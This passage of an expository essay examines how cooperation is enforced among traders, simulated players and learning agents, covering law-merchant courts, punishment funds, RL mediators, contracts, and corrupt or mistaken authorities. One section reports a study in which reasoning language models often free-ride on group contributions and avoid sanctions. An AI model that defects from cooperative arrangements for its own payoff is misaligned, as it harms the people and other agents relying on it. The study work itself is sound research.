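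The traders in this model have no reason to leave enforcement to others. A trader expects a partner with an unpaid judgment to cheat, so refusing to deal honestly with that partner is its best move anyway. A trader that doesn't ask about its partner can't appeal, so its partner will cheat it. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, by contrast, give up a profitable purchase each time they join a boycott.

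If everyone behaves as the model predicts, nobody pays for an appeal or a judgment, so the only running cost is Q. It takes a third of the profit from honest trade in the example above and half in two others. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states eventually took over enforcement largely because seizing a cheater's property saved merchants the cost of checking every partner's record. The condition above implies that an authority that can force payment could also deter the impatient traders with γ at 0.8, because it doesn't need cheaters to value future trade.

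The historical evidence is disputed. Milgrom and colleagues' main example is the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there. Even in Milgrom and colleagues' account, the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating. The mathematics still holds, but the fairs are poor evidence that a court can work without force.

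The model also depends on members having something to withhold. Traders can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, but agents in the berry field can't stop an idler from eating berries that others planted, so someone has to punish the idler by firing the beam.

### Paying into a punishment fund

Members could pay somebody else to do the punishing. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares this arrangement, called pool punishment, with the peer punishment described in earlier sections. Members pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will break the rule, and the fund then fines violators. The researchers liken this to paying towards a police force.

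Groups of five play a game in which each player may contribute 1 point, which the game triples and divides among the other four. Players can also stay out of the game and earn a guaranteed 1 point. In the researchers' simulations, a pool punisher contributes and also puts 0.7 points into the fund. Each free-rider loses 0.7 points for every pool punisher in its group. A peer punisher contributes and then gives up 0.7 points for each free-rider it fines, and each fine is 0.7 points.

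If all five players contribute and four of them pay into the fund, those four earn 1.3 each and the fifth earns 2. Players who copy whoever earns more will therefore stop paying into the fund. Pool punishment thus depends on second-order punishment, in which the fund also fines contributors who don't support it. With that fine, the fifth player loses 2.8 and ends up with −0.8.

The table shows the long-run results for a population of 100 players who copy successful strategies and very rarely try a new one at random.

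| Punishment available | No fines for failing to punish | Fines for failing to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% pool punishers | All pool punishers |
| Peer only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers | All pool punishers |

The fund makes it easier to identify members who shirk punishing. When everybody contributes, nobody gets punished, so a peer punisher looks exactly like someone who would never punish. Members of a pool pay in advance, which shows who supports punishment even when nobody is punished. In laboratory experiments with people, players similarly moved to pool punishment when it could penalise those who didn't support it.

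This stability lowers earnings. Each member of a group of pool punishers earns 1.3 points, whereas each member of a group of peer punishers with nobody to punish earns 2. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability. The fund must also leave members better off than people who stay out, so it can't take more than 1 point per player in this example.

Neither kind of punishment becomes established unless players can stay out of the game. In a compulsory game, free-riders take over permanently. If players can stay out, they abandon a group full of free-riders, and a few contributors can then start again with a small group. Agents in the berry field cannot stay out, and they learn from their own rewards instead of copying others, so the model's prediction may not apply to them.

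The fund settles who pays for punishment but not what to punish, since the model assumes that everyone recognises a free-rider. Sigmund and colleagues also say they didn't specify how such a fund arises or "who guards the guardians".

### Letting an authority act for its members

An authority can also enforce cooperation without fining anyone. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator, an extra learner that plays on behalf of any agent that agrees to it. At each decision, an agent either chooses its own action or commits, letting the mediator choose for it.

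In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both commit, and defect for the one who commits if the other doesn't. Committing then never earns a player less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player commits too. Without a mediator, the trained agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. With one, they committed about 96 per cent of the time, and the mediator then cooperated for them 98 per cent of the time.

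Larger groups bring back free-riding. Suppose three players can each contribute 1 point, which the game doubles and divides equally among all three. If all contribute, each earns 1. A mediator that only maximises its members' total reward will contribute whenever two players commit. Those two then earn 1/3 each, while the third stays out and earns 4/3.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore train a second version of the mediator under two constraints. On average, an agent that commits must do at least as well as it would have done alone, and an agent that stays out must do no better than if it had committed. In the three-player game, the best solution is for the mediator to contribute only 75 per cent of the time when one player stays out. This lowers the outsider's expected earnings to 1, the same as it would earn by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time.

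The table shows average rewards, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 100 means that everyone does.

| Players | No mediator | Unconstrained mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 65 | 89 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 82 |

In the two larger games, a coalition gains nothing by contributing until it has more than five members. This may be why few agents ever committed to the unconstrained mediator.

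The length of a commitment also matters. In a three-player game with ten turns, groups with the constrained mediator scored 48 when agents could decide each turn whether to commit and 99 when they had to commit for the whole game. A longer commitment lets the mediator trade a sacrifice now for a benefit later, but it also prevents agents from leaving if the mediator treats them badly.

One mediator chooses for all its members, so they don't have to predict one another's actions, which removes the coordination problem that the nine punishers faced. This assumes that the mediator is benevolent and that no agent can pretend to commit and then act for itself. The games were also deliberately simple, and the best joint action was obvious in most of them. Ivanov and colleagues mention mediators that only recommend actions but leave them to future work, so their results don't show how much of the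 benefit comes from the mediator's power to act.

Agents can also bind themselves through contracts, an approach that Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell develop in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). According to Ivanov and colleagues, one agent acts as a principal that may pay the others, and the agents learn how large the payments should be. In the three-player game above, an agent that keeps its point instead of contributing gains 1/3. A contract that made it pay the others 0.4 for doing so would remove the incentive, and nobody would have to pay if everyone complied.

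Such a contract still needs something to carry out the payment. In a simulation the software can do it, but agents owned by different companies would need a court, a deposit or some other guarantee. If the contract binds only those who sign it, an agent can also stay out and benefit from the others' contributions. Someone must also decide which acts to punish. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the researchers fixed in advance which acts trigger a payment, and describe learning both the acts and the amounts as an open problem.

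A tax applies to everyone, whether or not they agree to it. Ivanov and colleagues cite *The AI Economist*, in which a planner uses reinforcement learning to set tax policy while the agents it taxes also learn. Making the tax compulsory prevents agents from opting out, but it also means they can't protest by leaving.

All these authorities are still present when the trained agents act. But in the taboo experiment, the rule existed only in the reward function. If agents trained that way later began to punish the wrong acts, no institution would correct them.

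### Language models that choose whether to face sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents would choose to live under sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game based on an experiment with people. At the start of each round, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members.

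Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Spending one token gave another member one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. The article describes these 20 tokens as a benefit of joining, which would make joining a very easy choice. But the reported payoffs of about 40 tokens per round for the model o1-mini are possible only if agents in the other group also received the extra 20 tokens.

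The prompts explained the rules without telling the agents what to aim for. The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as free-riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
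| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100.0% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93 per cent of them were in the sanctioning group by the end.

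The free-riding models gave reasons that resemble textbook game theory. For example, o1-mini writes that without sanctions it can maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing. This is correct for a single round, because in a group of seven each token contributed returns only 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent that gives all 20 loses about 15 tokens. But by the same reasoning, an agent should join the sanctioning group if its members enforce contributions, because a group in which everyone contributes earns 12 tokens more per agent. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons, agents in groups that drifted towards defection appealed more often to equilibrium strategies and to avoiding complexity, while those in cooperative groups spoke more about the benefit to everyone.

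The models' stated reasons may not have caused their choices, and reasoning alone doesn't explain the pattern. The medium-effort version of o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, while GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, joined only 59 per cent of the time. The models also differ in many ways other than how long they reason. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each, and all the runs took place in early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

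The sanctioning group has no authority that rules or punishes. Its members can sanction one another, but the models seldom punished. People gave about 17 punishments for every ten rewards, whereas Llama 3.3 gave fewer than one and GPT-4o gave practically none. Yet punishing takes few tokens in this game. If six members each spent one token to punish an agent that contributed nothing, that agent would lose 18 tokens, more than the 15 it had gained. Llama's groups cooperated without much need for punishment. The experiment therefore shows that some models will choose a group with sanctions, but not that they would enforce its norm against determined free-riders.

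### Corrupt and mistaken authorities

People have a reason to bribe an authority that can punish them. Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, published in 2017, in which people contributed to a common fund. A randomly chosen leader could use tax money to punish them, and in some versions players could also bribe the leader. Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25 per cent. Giving leaders more power to punish usually raises contributions in games like this, but it lowered them when bribery was possible.

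Corrupt punishers can also reduce trust and cooperation among people. *Corrupt Third-Parties Undermine Trust and Cooperation* reaches this conclusion from five studies. A corrupt authority may therefore weaken cooperation that members would otherwise manage by themselves. The studies involved people, and learning agents may react differently. But a learned regulator that is rewarded for taking payments has the same incentive to take them as a human leader.

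Removing the power to punish doesn't remove the opportunity for bribery. In the law merchant model, a judge could threaten to report that an honest trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand for ever. A trader then does best to refuse and miss one trade, and the judge loses a fee. This works when

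α − Q ≤ (1 − Q) × γ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the most a trader could gain by paying a tiny bribe, cheating its partner and leaving the market for good. In the earlier example this is 6.7, while future honest trade is worth 6, so traders who could barely sustain honest trade can't resist extortion. Resisting it would require γ of at least 0.91 instead of 0.90. Milgrom and colleagues consider it harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real unpaid judgment, because both the judge and the cheater gain.

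Muthukrishna and colleagues found that transparency, a common proposal for keeping authorities honest, helped in some conditions. But it could reduce contributions further where leaders were weak and the common fund brought poor returns, possibly because transparency also shows everyone how common bribery is.

Members can also defend themselves by leaving, but this protects them only from being worse off than they would be alone. Ivanov and colleagues tested a two-player game in which the highest total reward, 5 points, is possible only if the second player gets nothing. When the unconstrained mediator tried to make this sacrifice for the second player, that player refused to commit. The constrained mediator instead mixed the sacrifice with ordinary cooperation, and both players nearly always committed. On average, the first player earned about 3.2 points and the second about 1.2, barely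 more than the 1 point each would earn without cooperation.

Rival authorities make it easier to leave any one of them, but they can weaken punishment. Milgrom and colleagues argue that smaller fairs struggled to compete with Champagne because a merchant could cheat at a small fair and then go back to trade at the large one. When rival authorities disagree, agents also face again the problem of choosing which one to follow.

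An honest authority can also make mistakes. Suppose a judge misclassifies 13 per cent of cases, and a second judge hears appeals, with the same error rate but independent mistakes. If the losing side always appeals, the second judge decides every case and the error rate is still 13 per cent. If only parties with a just complaint appeal, the error rate falls to 1.7 per cent. Charging a fee to appeal can achieve this. With a penalty of 10 points at stake, an appeal is worth 8.7 points on average to someone the first judge wrongly condemned, but only 1.3 to someone rightly condemned. Any fee between those amounts deters only the unfounded appeals, provided the parties know whether they broke the rule.

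Leaving punishment to the members adds a check, because they can refuse to carry out a bad ruling. The table assumes that each of the nine punishers also misclassifies 13 per cent of acts, independently of the judge and of one another, and that punishment still needs six of them.

| Who decides whether to punish | Violations punished | Harmless acts punished |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 87% | 13% |
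| The judge, if at least six members agree | 85% | 0.004% |

The members' veto prevents nearly all wrongful punishments and lets off only a few more violators. If half of all acts are violations, an agent that agrees with a ruling can be about 97 per cent sure that enough others will join it. The veto would also stop a bribed judge from having innocent agents punished, though not from letting guilty ones go.

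The benefit depends heavily on the members making independent mistakes. Agents running on the same language model may misread a rule in the same way, or defer to the judge because of its title. If members accept every ruling, wrongful punishments return to 13 per cent. Refusals are also harder to interpret when members judge for themselves, just as they are when Hadfield and Weingast's buyers disagree.

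Experiments with learning agents could separate the effects of bad rules from those of bad officials. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) uses a suitable design with people, in which citizens contribute to a common fund and an official can punish them. The experiment separately varies whether citizens can bribe the official and whether the rules protect high contributors from punishment. With learning agents, researchers could also vary whether the official punishes directly or depends on other agents to carry out its rulings.
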